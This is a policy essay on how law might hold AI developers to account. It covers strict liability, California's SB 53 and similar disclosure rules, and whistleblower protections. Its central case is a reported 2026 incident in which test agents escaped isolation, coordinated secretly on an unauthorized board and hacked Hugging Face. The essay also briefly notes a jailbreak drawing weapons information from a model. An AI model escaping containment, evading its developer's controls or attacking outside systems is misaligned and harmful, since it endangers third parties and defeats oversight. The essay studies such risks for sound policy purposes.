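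In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The independent evaluator METR found that more than 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them carried out the attack, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

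The federal hacking law doesn't fit these events well. Prosecutors have to show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to hack anyone. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes law professor Paul Ohm's testimony that the reports would read like a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". But Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he would not pursue a charge under the law as it stands. Attorney Elimu Kajunju thought only the first company to have such an incident could plead ignorance, because after several incidents everyone knows what the agents can do.

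California sued OpenAI on November 16 under laws that are not specific to AI. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices, pay penalties and give up any profits from the conduct. None of this would directly compensate Hugging Face.

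### What California has to prove

Under the unfair competition law, the state can win by showing that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public, without finding a customer who relied on them and lost money. According to the complaint, OpenAI promised that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but it missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped and learned of the attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it. If the state can prove this, its deception claim looks strong.

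Public nuisance is harder to prove. The state has to show a substantial and unreasonable interference with something the public shares, and a break-in at one company may not be enough. In its complaint, the state therefore lists attacks on other organizations and says OpenAI admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also argues that everyone with a computer connected to the internet has to pay for protection against OpenAI's experiments.

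OpenAI's knowledge of the danger will matter too. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld nuisance liability for manufacturers that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. Bonta argues that the break-in was foreseeable because OpenAI has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The argument is fair, but it means a company's warnings about a risk can become evidence against it.

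OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit appears to single the company out for a problem that every major lab has identified. This is partly fair, since Johnson also discusses hacks by models from Anthropic, Meta and Google. In a negligence case, OpenAI could use this to argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, although a court can find a whole industry careless.

### Would strict liability have helped?

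If Hugging Face sued for its losses under negligence law, it would have to show that a reasonable developer would have built a better testing environment or watched it more closely. OpenAI holds much of the evidence, and Bonta alleges that even the state's subpoenas produced little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Hugging Face would not have to prove negligence under a strict liability rule that covered hacking. OpenAI has said that its agents carried out the attack, so the main dispute would be over how much it should pay.

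Yet none of the strict liability rules on offer would clearly cover the break-in. The damage was probably far below the ARCH Act's thresholds. The AI LEAD Act's strict liability applies to products that were defective "at the time of sale or distribution", but OpenAI was still testing these models internally. The European directive covers products that a company has put on the market or into service, and Hugging Face could not claim under it anyway because only individuals can.

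The Hawley-Murphy bill fits better, even though it is based on fault. It could not make the July attack a crime retroactively, but after a similar attack prosecutors would have to prove that the company's safeguards were unreasonable, rather than that anyone there intended a break-in. OpenAI deliberately removes some protections when it trains and tests experimental models, according to California's complaint, so the case would probably depend on how well it had isolated and monitored those models.

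This gap matters for catastrophic risk because a dangerous model could do damage before its developer releases it. Of the strict rules, only the ARCH Act expressly covers development and training, but it would not apply to an escape until the damage was catastrophic. A developer could have many less damaging escapes, each a warning of something worse, and owe nothing under the act.

California's suit would also let a court order a company to change how it runs its tests. Strict liability would make the company pay for every accident but leave it to decide how to test. A court order is a more direct check on the company's power, although it requires a judge to work out what safe testing involves.

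### Who gains bargaining power?

Strict liability makes the threat of a lawsuit more credible. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that someone has lost $2 million. Under negligence, she would need experts and internal documents, so a lawsuit would cost her $1 million and have a 40% chance of success. She would expect to recover only $800,000, so she would not sue, and the company could ignore her. If strict liability cut her costs to $300,000 and raised her chances to 80%, she would expect to recover $1.6 million, and the company would have good reason to offer a settlement.

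The ARCH Act would give this advantage only to victims of catastrophes. The AI LEAD Act would help many more people because it covers everyday injuries and lets successful plaintiffs recover their lawyers' fees. However, plaintiffs would usually still have to prove carelessness or a defect. The AI LEAD Act would therefore strengthen ordinary people's position against AI companies more than the ARCH Act would, but it would probably do less to deter developers from training dangerous models.

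Both bills would also help small businesses that buy AI from large developers. The Future of Life Institute says developers use contracts to push liability onto customers who have little ability to test or fix the model. The ARCH Act would void any clause that made a customer cover the developer's liability under the act, and the AI LEAD Act would ban clauses that unreasonably limit a developer's liability. Developers might raise their prices in response.

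One provision of the AI LEAD Act, however, favors large AI companies. If a developer is insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts, the business that used its system may have to pay in its place. This gives victims someone to sue, but it also gives a hospital or bank a reason to buy from Google rather than a start-up, because Google is much less likely to become insolvent and leave its customer liable.

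### Insurance, thresholds and caps

Whether only the largest companies can afford to be liable, as critics often say, depends on the details. Strict liability alone would put more pressure on a richer company than a poorer one, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose two developers, one with $500 billion in assets and one with $3 billion, each have a 0.1% chance a year of causing a $20 billion disaster. The richer one would pay an average of $20 million a year, and the poorer one only $3 million.

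Compulsory insurance reverses this. At a fair price, each company would pay a premium of $20 million a year, which is trivial for the richer one but about 0.7% of the poorer one's total assets. The ARCH Act doesn't require insurance, so it avoids giving the largest developers this advantage, but it also gives a poorly funded developer less reason to be careful.

A cap on damages would help the richer company most. If the law limited liability to $3 billion, that company's expected cost would fall from $20 million to $3 million, while the poorer company's would stay the same. Neither the ARCH Act nor the AI LEAD Act caps compensation. The old European directive allowed countries to set a ceiling of €70 million or more for deaths and injuries from identical products with the same defect, but the revised directive does not.

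The cost of defending a lawsuit, like that of audits and reports, is harder for small companies to bear. The ARCH Act's compute threshold protects small developers until they try to catch up with the leaders, when a single large training run would make them strictly liable. The AI LEAD Act has no threshold, so a two-person company would face the same claims as Google from the start. According to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*, some state bills instead protect companies that follow recognized risk management practices. Following them is easier for a company that already has a compliance department.

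Industry lawyers raise other objections. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) points out that systems that learn are hard to assess for a defect "at the time of sale", and that the AI LEAD Act would apply to harm that happened before it passed. The objection to retroactivity is convincing even to someone who wants strong deterrence, because a new law cannot change decisions that companies have already made. Defects are also hard to define, but this is a better argument against product liability than against ARCH-style strict liability, which does not require a defect.

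### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can download, run and modify it. This spreads power, because users do not depend on the developer's prices or permission. But the developer also cannot monitor how people use the model, stop them from removing its safety training, or take it back.

The ARCH Act would make a frontier developer strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes caused by an open-weight model, or by anything built from it, for five years after release. If a small company removed the safeguards and a terrorist used the result, only the original developer would be liable under the act. It is unclear whether the five-year limit would protect that developer, because another clause makes developers liable for all catastrophic harm from frontier models, with no time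 limit. The open-weight clause also refers to "high-capability" models, a term the bill never properly defines.

Under the AI LEAD Act, a developer is not strictly liable for harm caused solely by a substantial modification that it did not authorize and could not reasonably have anticipated. Developers of open-weight models would probably rely on this defense, but users now remove safeguards so often that a court may find the developers should have expected it. The European directive exempts free and open-source software only if nobody supplies it as part of a commercial activity, which would help hobbyists more than large companies.

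More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that these models strengthen defenses and increase transparency. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks they are more likely to do the opposite. 葉 reports both positions and adds that the British security company Mindgard got Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, to produce dangerous information about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Users can trick closed models in similar ways, so this is only modest evidence against open weights. The stronger argument against them is that the developer of a closed model can fix the problem for everyone.

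Under strict liability, a company could reasonably decide to keep its model's weights private, even though releasing them would be legal, because it might have to pay for every foreseeable catastrophe involving any version of the model. Keeping the weights private would lower the risk of misuse but make users more dependent on a few companies. It might also push users toward foreign models whose developers ignore American court judgments. The ARCH Act exempts businesses that use such models, so victims of a disaster might have nobody to collect from under the act. The AI LEAD Act would let victims sue those businesses. That would make American companies more cautious about using Chinese open-weight models and give American developers some protection from these cheaper rivals.

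## Does forcing AI developers to disclose their risks hold them to account, or spread dangerous knowledge?

Courts, insurers and regulators can judge a developer only if they can find out what it knew and did, and most of that information is inside the company. Since January 1, 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report certain accidents to the state. The law gives outsiders a way to check on a company, but an honest account of what a model can do may also help someone who wants to misuse it.

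### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 is a milder successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), set out a "trust but verify" approach. A California Assembly committee analysis called the new bill "very light-touch". *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers also weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry, giving up provisions on safety and liability.

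Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a frontier developer is anyone who has trained one or started to. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The law works in five steps:

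1. A large developer publishes a safety framework. It explains how the company decides that a model's abilities are dangerous, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The company has to follow its own framework, review it every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.
2. When a developer releases a new frontier model, it publishes a report. Small developers need only give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. Large ones also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the part outside evaluators played.
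3. A large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. It does this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.
4. A developer reports a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.
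5. If a large developer breaks these rules, or its own framework, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. Nobody else can sue for these penalties.

SB 53 also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The law protects some whistleblowers and includes plans for a public computing cluster.

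The penalties are small. With revenue of $30 billion a year, Anthropic would take in $1 million about every 18 minutes. A fine of that size would matter mainly for the publicity, or for a court's finding that the company broke its word.

### New York, Illinois, Europe and Congress

New York enacted its RAISE Act in December 2025 and amended it the following March to align it with SB 53, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The act still differs from SB 53 in giving developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident, allowing penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, and creating an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. It takes effect in January 2027.

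Illinois's SB 315 requires similar frameworks and reports, but goes further on verification by making frontier developers hire an independent auditor every year, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The law also specifies what the auditor may see and what the company must publish afterward. California has since passed two laws to set standards for AI auditors and require them to register, and Virginia is studying how to license them.

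In Europe, more of the information goes to the regulator and less to the public. Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. This category includes models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply. Companies that sign it give the AI Office a safety framework and a detailed report on each model, but publish only summaries, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risk. The Commission can demand more information and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $30 billion in revenue could be fined up to $900 million.

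Congress had not passed an equivalent by early December 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, with support from both parties. It would require risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI supports it, as CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3 unless both chambers pass it first.

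Senators have been working on a measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure rules, according to *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026). A separate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so a weak national law could leave Californians with less information than they have now.

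### What SB 53's first year showed

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was an early test of SB 53's reporting rule. California officials said the attack fell short of the reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

Under SB 53, a theft of model weights or a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The only category that requires no harm covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased, and it doesn't count if it happened in a test designed to provoke it. The secret coordination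 among OpenAI's agents seems close to this, but getting around controls doesn't necessarily involve deceiving the developer.

OpenAI disclosed the break-in anyway. In August it asked California to extend SB 53, which it had opposed a year earlier, to models still in training or testing. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants developers to monitor for behavior that could get past a third party's security and expose that party's confidential information. This would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but not an escape that reached only OpenAI's own computers.

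The proposal might also help OpenAI commercially, although the gap in the law is real either way. Technology executive Darren Kimura said competitors may be less able than OpenAI to absorb the cost of stronger security (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). OpenAI says its new safeguards have caused great cost and delay.

Europe's rule has a similar weakness. Developers must report a "serious incident", which the AI Act defines by harm such as a death or serious property damage. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public software repository. The company has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks uncertainty about what the duty covers may be part of the reason.

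The most detailed public complaint about compliance with SB 53 comes from the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog. In May, OpenAI published a framework promising to assign each new model one of three risk tiers in each of four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full version of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them, according to Forlini and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

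OpenAI says it is confident it has complied. It did assess the models under its older Preparedness Framework, and placed Astra in the highest category for cyberattacks. But the Midas Project says that framework includes no assessment of loss of control, the danger the summer's escapes had made most obvious. The complaint looks strong on its face, since it is easy to check whether OpenAI assigned the tiers it promised. If the attorney general treated each release as one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI relies on older laws instead.

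*Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Ziosi et al., 2026), sees SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence for later laws. Regulating too early could lock in rules that don't work, while waiting could leave the public exposed, so the law lets companies choose their own safety practices but makes them disclose what they are doing. The report calls SB 53 a critical first step and says California also needs better ways to evaluate models, more information about serious incidents and a plan for AI that automates AI research.

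This is a reasonable defense of starting with disclosure. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, also argues that mandatory transparency suits a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But a law meant to gather evidence should have collected a report on the year's best-known AI accident.

### Most of Anthropic's models may be exempt

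SB 53 uses training compute to identify the models most likely to be dangerous. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended compute thresholds only as a first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look, and said regulators should update the thresholds and add other measures.

Training compute used to work fairly well as a filter. When European lawmakers drafted the AI Act, the initial stage of training used 90 to 99% of a model's training compute, and more compute reliably meant a more capable model, according to Epoch AI. Developers now get much of their improvement in other ways, such as training a model on text written by another model. SB 53 counts the compute for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but does not mention the compute used to produce such text.

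On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations to train than the threshold of 10²⁶. That count includes the later stages of training, as *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) noted on the forum LessWrong. Another commenter there pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more.

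Anthropic would probably still count as a frontier developer, because a single training run above the threshold is enough. But SB 53's duties to publish risk assessments and report incidents cover only frontier models. California would therefore not require Anthropic to disclose the risks of a Claude model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, however capable the model was, though the EU's rules would cover it. The ARCH Act avoids this problem because its threshold applies to the developer rather than the model.

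The gap will probably grow. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training becomes about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, abilities that took 10²⁶ operations at the start of 2026 would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two years, which is below even the European threshold.

Forecasters had been more worried that too many models would exceed the EU's compute threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expected between 103 and 306 to do so by the end of 2028, which could leave regulators with more paperwork than they can handle. They may still be right. A fixed threshold can capture many ordinary models from companies that use compute freely while missing a more dangerous one from a company that uses it efficiently.

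California could lower its threshold to 10²⁵ without burdening small companies much, because the revenue test would still exempt them from the most demanding duties. This would close most of the present gap, but a start-up with little revenue and a very dangerous model would have to publish only the model's intended uses, not an assessment of its risks.

By January 1, 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions. It must consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law will apply to them and whether outsiders can check. Companies can estimate compute before they start training, but outsiders can't easily verify it, and Kaplan says that public estimates for Claude models have usually been too high. A test of dangerous abilities would be more relevant to the risk, but nobody can run it until the model exists. Kaplan also discusses limiting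 AI development based on a model's pretraining loss, a measure of how well it predicts text. But this loss doesn't reflect what a model learns in later training, and labs rarely publish it.

A simpler rule would cover every model that a large frontier developer releases or uses extensively, and let the company file a short report for any that are clearly weaker than its existing models. Regulators would then depend less on guessing which technical measure will still be useful in two years.

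### Who can use the information?

Courts can make the most direct use of what a company discloses. An injured person couldn't sue under SB 53 itself, but she could use a developer's safety framework in a lawsuit on other grounds, much as California is using OpenAI's public promises about testing. If the developer had promised a safeguard and then left it out, a jury might take this as evidence of carelessness.

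Brookings, a research institute in Washington, goes further and says SB 53's standard for catastrophic risk creates a duty of care that courts can evaluate. This overstates the law, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they write but does not set a minimum level of safety for those frameworks.

Investors and insurers can respond without going to court. If an insurer learned that a model had reached the developer's highest risk category for cyberattacks, it could charge more or refuse cover. Competitors could copy a safeguard that worked or use a rival's poor results to win customers. But they would also learn how far ahead a rival was, which can make a race more dangerous. Voters and legislators can use disclosures to find gaps in the law, as they did after the attack on Hugging Face.

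The Midas Project's complaint is a good example of accountability from outside the government. The small nonprofit compared OpenAI's framework with the company's reports on new models and found that they didn't match. It didn't need a subpoena or access to the models to do this.

### The safest promise is a vague one

The complaint also shows why companies might promise less. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Forlini and Nolan. If one developer promises to publish a risk tier for every model in four categories, and another promises to consider relevant risks where appropriate, an outsider could catch only the first breaking its promise. The more careful company therefore takes on more legal risk under SB 53.

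A company can replace a specific promise with a weaker one, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The embarrassment discourages this somewhat, but probably least when every developer is loosening its rules at once. Regulators could prevent much of this by requiring each framework to name, at a minimum, the tests the company will run, the results that would make it delay a release, and the person who decides.

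CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that bills in several states, including Michigan and Massachusetts, are converging on published safety frameworks. This should make companies easier to compare, but shared rules can also be vague.

Even a detailed report may be wrong. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, but not to undergo an audit. When a company reports a low risk of misuse, readers may not know whether it chose easy tests or ran them badly. Illinois's annual audits should help if the auditors are competent and independent.

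Independent experts may be hard to find in such a small field. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers is now at OpenAI. None of this is improper, and the state needs people who understand the technology, but the companies can usually pay them more.

Auditors also face a conflict of interest if developers choose and pay them. The Transparency Coalition compares AI auditors to accounting firms and argues that auditors have strong reasons to be honest, because Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving the accounts of Enron, the energy company brought down by fraud. However, the threat of collapse did not stop Andersen from approving the accounts, and an auditor's collapse after an AI catastrophe would not undo the harm.

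### When true information is dangerous

Knowing more about a danger doesn't always make people safer. In a 2011 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

He distinguished several kinds. Specific data can be hazardous, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen. A general idea can also be hazardous, even without the details needed to carry it out. Drawing attention to one fact among thousands of public ones can be hazardous too, because it can show an attacker where to look.

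Safety reports are unlikely to contain instructions for making a weapon, but an attacker could still learn from them which model gives the best help, which stage of a project it helps with most, or which kinds of request its filters tend to miss. Details of a developer's security could help a thief steal the model.

The harm from disclosure depends on what attackers could find out for themselves. If a model is available to the public, anyone can compare it with its competitors, so publishing its general level of ability tells attackers little. Publishing an unpatched weakness in its safeguards could help them more, because finding one may take months of skilled work. Researchers who find flaws in software often tell the manufacturer first and publish after a fixed period, commonly 90 days. This works less well for open-weight models, because the developer can't repair copies that people have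 already downloaded.

Secrecy also harms people. If a developer hides that its model can help with biological weapons, companies that make DNA to order may not know to screen their customers more carefully. Hospitals and rival developers would not be warned either.

A report may also help competitors catch up by revealing how a company trained a model, or how much of its research AI now does. This may be bad for safety if the competitors are less careful, but it is also bad for the company's profits. When a company withholds such details, outsiders will often find it hard to tell whether it is trying to protect safety or profits.

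### What companies may black out

SB 53 lets a developer redact a published document when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

These grounds protect different people, since publishing an unpatched weakness could endanger the public, while publishing a trade secret mainly hurts its owner. In a post for the *American University Business Law Review*, Martinez discusses the conflict between public disclosure and trade secret law. SB 53 resolves much of this conflict in the companies' favor, because it doesn't require weighing the public's need to know about a risk against the value of the secret.

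It also doesn't require anyone to approve a redaction. An unjustified redaction could make a document noncompliant and lead to a penalty, but the attorney general would first have to suspect a problem and then obtain the full version. California's complaint about OpenAI's response to the state's subpoenas suggests that obtaining it could be difficult.

### A worrying result on a biological test

Suppose a developer tests whether its new model could help people without scientific training plan a biological attack. In this invented example, untrained volunteers answer 20% of the planning questions correctly with an ordinary search engine and 55% with the model, while trained biologists score 60% without the model. The developer's framework calls for stronger safeguards before release when a test gives such a result.

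Tiered disclosure gives different groups different amounts of detail, so the developer doesn't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Publishing every question and answer would give attackers a guide to what the model does best, but if the developer published nothing, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had followed its framework.

| Who | What they see | What they can do |
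|---|---|---|
| The public | The kind of test, the rough size of the improvement, the fact that the model crossed the threshold, and the safeguards the developer added | Compare the decision with the framework and question the release |
| Independent auditors | The questions, the answers, the scoring method and the model itself | Repeat the test and say publicly whether the summary is fair |
| Regulators | The auditors' full findings and any weakness the developer has not yet fixed | Warn other agencies and, if the law allows, delay the release |

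The public version could say that the model helped untrained people perform almost as well as specialists on some planning tasks, and that an outside team had confirmed this. It could omit the pathogen, the tasks and the requests that got past the filters. An attacker would learn little beyond the fact that the model is capable, but a journalist could ask why the company released it a week later.

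SB 53 would require only part of this. If the developer ran the test in March and released the model in September, it would not have to publish the result until the release, and then only in summary. It might not have to tell the state any earlier, because the confidential summaries cover risks from the company's internal use of its models, and the company could argue that they don't cover a test of what outsiders might do with the model. There would be no incident to report, since nobody had been hurt. If the model had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, the developer would not have to publish the result at all.

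California also could not delay the release, because SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services receive reports and pass them on but gives it no power to stop a model. Reporting a result like this one to the regulator in March would be most useful if the regulator could act before September.

### Who checks the secrets?

A tiered system depends on trust in the people who see more than the public does. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how this can work and what can go wrong. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to remove nonpublic information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

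METR had negotiated the right to tell readers that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it. It was also free to share its overall conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers still had to take much of METR's reasoning on trust, but they knew which parts.

Any law that requires audits should give auditors this right. A company might still have good reasons to remove a passage, but it could no longer hide how much the passage mattered. The protection is weaker when it depends on a private agreement, because a developer can refuse the terms or choose a more obliging evaluator next time. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give evaluators from several organizations about as much access as its own risk team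 has. That would be a considerable improvement, but Anthropic could withdraw the access at any time.

Auditors can describe a disputed redaction but can't overrule it. A regulator or judge could overrule it after reading the full version in private. The law could also require stronger justification for redactions that protect trade secrets than for those that protect the public from danger, and make each redaction expire on a set date unless the company renews it. Developers already have to keep the unredacted documents, so sending a copy to the state would add little work. The main drawback is that a government archive of every developer's weaknesses would attract spies, so the state might do better to inspect the documents at the company's offices.

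Officials can be too secretive as well. SB 53 exempts incident reports and the summaries of internal risks from California's public records law. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual report on incidents, but it will anonymize and combine the information, so Californians may learn how many serious incidents occurred but not which companies were responsible. Naming the company would seldom help anyone repeat an attack, though the technical details may need to stay secret.

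## Can employees who see a danger report it safely?

Employees are often best placed to notice what a company has left out of its safety reports. An engineer may know that a test went badly or that a colleague switched off a safeguard. But in most of the United States, a private company can legally fire her for raising the alarm unless she was reporting a breach of the law.

### Why ordinary whistleblower law fits AI poorly

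No single federal law protects all whistleblowers at private companies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) that federal protections for these workers generally apply to particular kinds of wrongdoing, which seldom include what AI researchers warn about. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of danger, but only by government employees. Most states protect only reports of legal violations, though New York is an exception.

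Many of the risks that worry AI researchers come from legal activities. No federal law specifically prohibits a company from training a model that could help someone make a pathogen, or from testing a hacking agent in a badly built environment.

SB 53 has indirectly narrowed this gap. California's general labor law protects any employee who reports what she reasonably believes is a violation of a statute. A large developer now violates SB 53 if it breaks its own safety framework, so the labor law protects employees who report such a breach. Companies therefore have another reason to keep the commitments in their frameworks vague.

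### OpenAI's exit agreements

The demand for a law specific to AI goes back to a dispute at OpenAI in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a departing researcher, had to choose between signing a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company and risking nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. He refused to sign. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the law offered him little protection, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

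In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of the signers were current or former OpenAI employees, and two were from Google DeepMind. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organization. They also wanted companies to tolerate public disclosures until such a channel existed.

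Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signers gave few details of the dangers they had seen. The complaint is reasonable, but the signers said confidentiality agreements prevented them from speaking. Readers could not tell whether the missing details were alarming or there was little to reveal.

### Who may report what, and to whom

The main American proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a Senate bill that Republican Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with Democrat Chris Coons and four other senators. The table compares it with the laws already in force in California and Europe.

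| Law or bill | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | The attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues in the same group who can investigate or fix the problem | A lawsuit, with court orders and lawyers' fees |
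| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors | A violation of federal law involving AI, a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, supervisors, and colleagues who can act | Reinstatement, double back pay, compensation and legal costs |
| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, contractors, shareholders, volunteers, trainees and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws | Company channels, authorities and, under certain conditions, the public | Set by national law, with the employer having to justify its treatment of the worker |

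Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 limited who qualifies for protection and weakened other safeguards, leaving the protections narrower than critics wanted. An engineer who runs a data center and notices a dangerous experiment may not qualify, because managing that risk isn't her job. The European whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026, and the European Commission's AI Office has an anonymous reporting tool.

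Grassley's bill had not moved since it was referred to a Senate committee, according to a June 2026 update of LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. That month, Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment extended the protections to contractors, but the original bill already covered them. The defense bill was apparently still open to changes in October, when the Center for American Progress urged additions to it in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. Both versions will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3 unless the final defense bill includes the amendment.

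*The Great American AI Act* (2026), a June discussion draft from the U.S. House of Representatives, also contains a section against retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues regard it as a step in the same direction, though they consider Grassley's bill the strongest. The draft would also make large developers give licensed auditors access to staff and unredacted records. It would override state laws on model development, which might displace parts of SB 53.

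The differences in wording would matter in a case like the July break-in at Hugging Face. Suppose an OpenAI engineer had noticed in June that the company's hacking agents could escape from their test environment, and her manager had ignored her.

An employee could use SB 53's danger clause only if she had good reason to fear a catastrophe as the law defines it, such as one that kills more than 50 people. A break-in at another software company would rarely qualify. If the weak environment also violated a commitment in OpenAI's safety framework, she could report that violation instead.

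Under Grassley's bill, she would need to reasonably believe that OpenAI had failed to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. That standard is much easier to meet, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal law has used the phrase for decades without requiring a catastrophe. OpenAI could still argue that the danger was too vague or that its response was adequate.

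Under European law, an employee could report her company's failure to reduce systemic risk as a breach of the AI Act. But if she worked in San Francisco and was fired for it, a European court could do little to get her job back.

### What the bills leave out

Under Grassley's bill, a contract could not take away an employee's right to report. But an employee who doesn't know this may stay silent anyway. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March report by the Government Accountability Office, which found that sweeping nondisclosure agreements discourage employees from reporting even when no court would enforce them.

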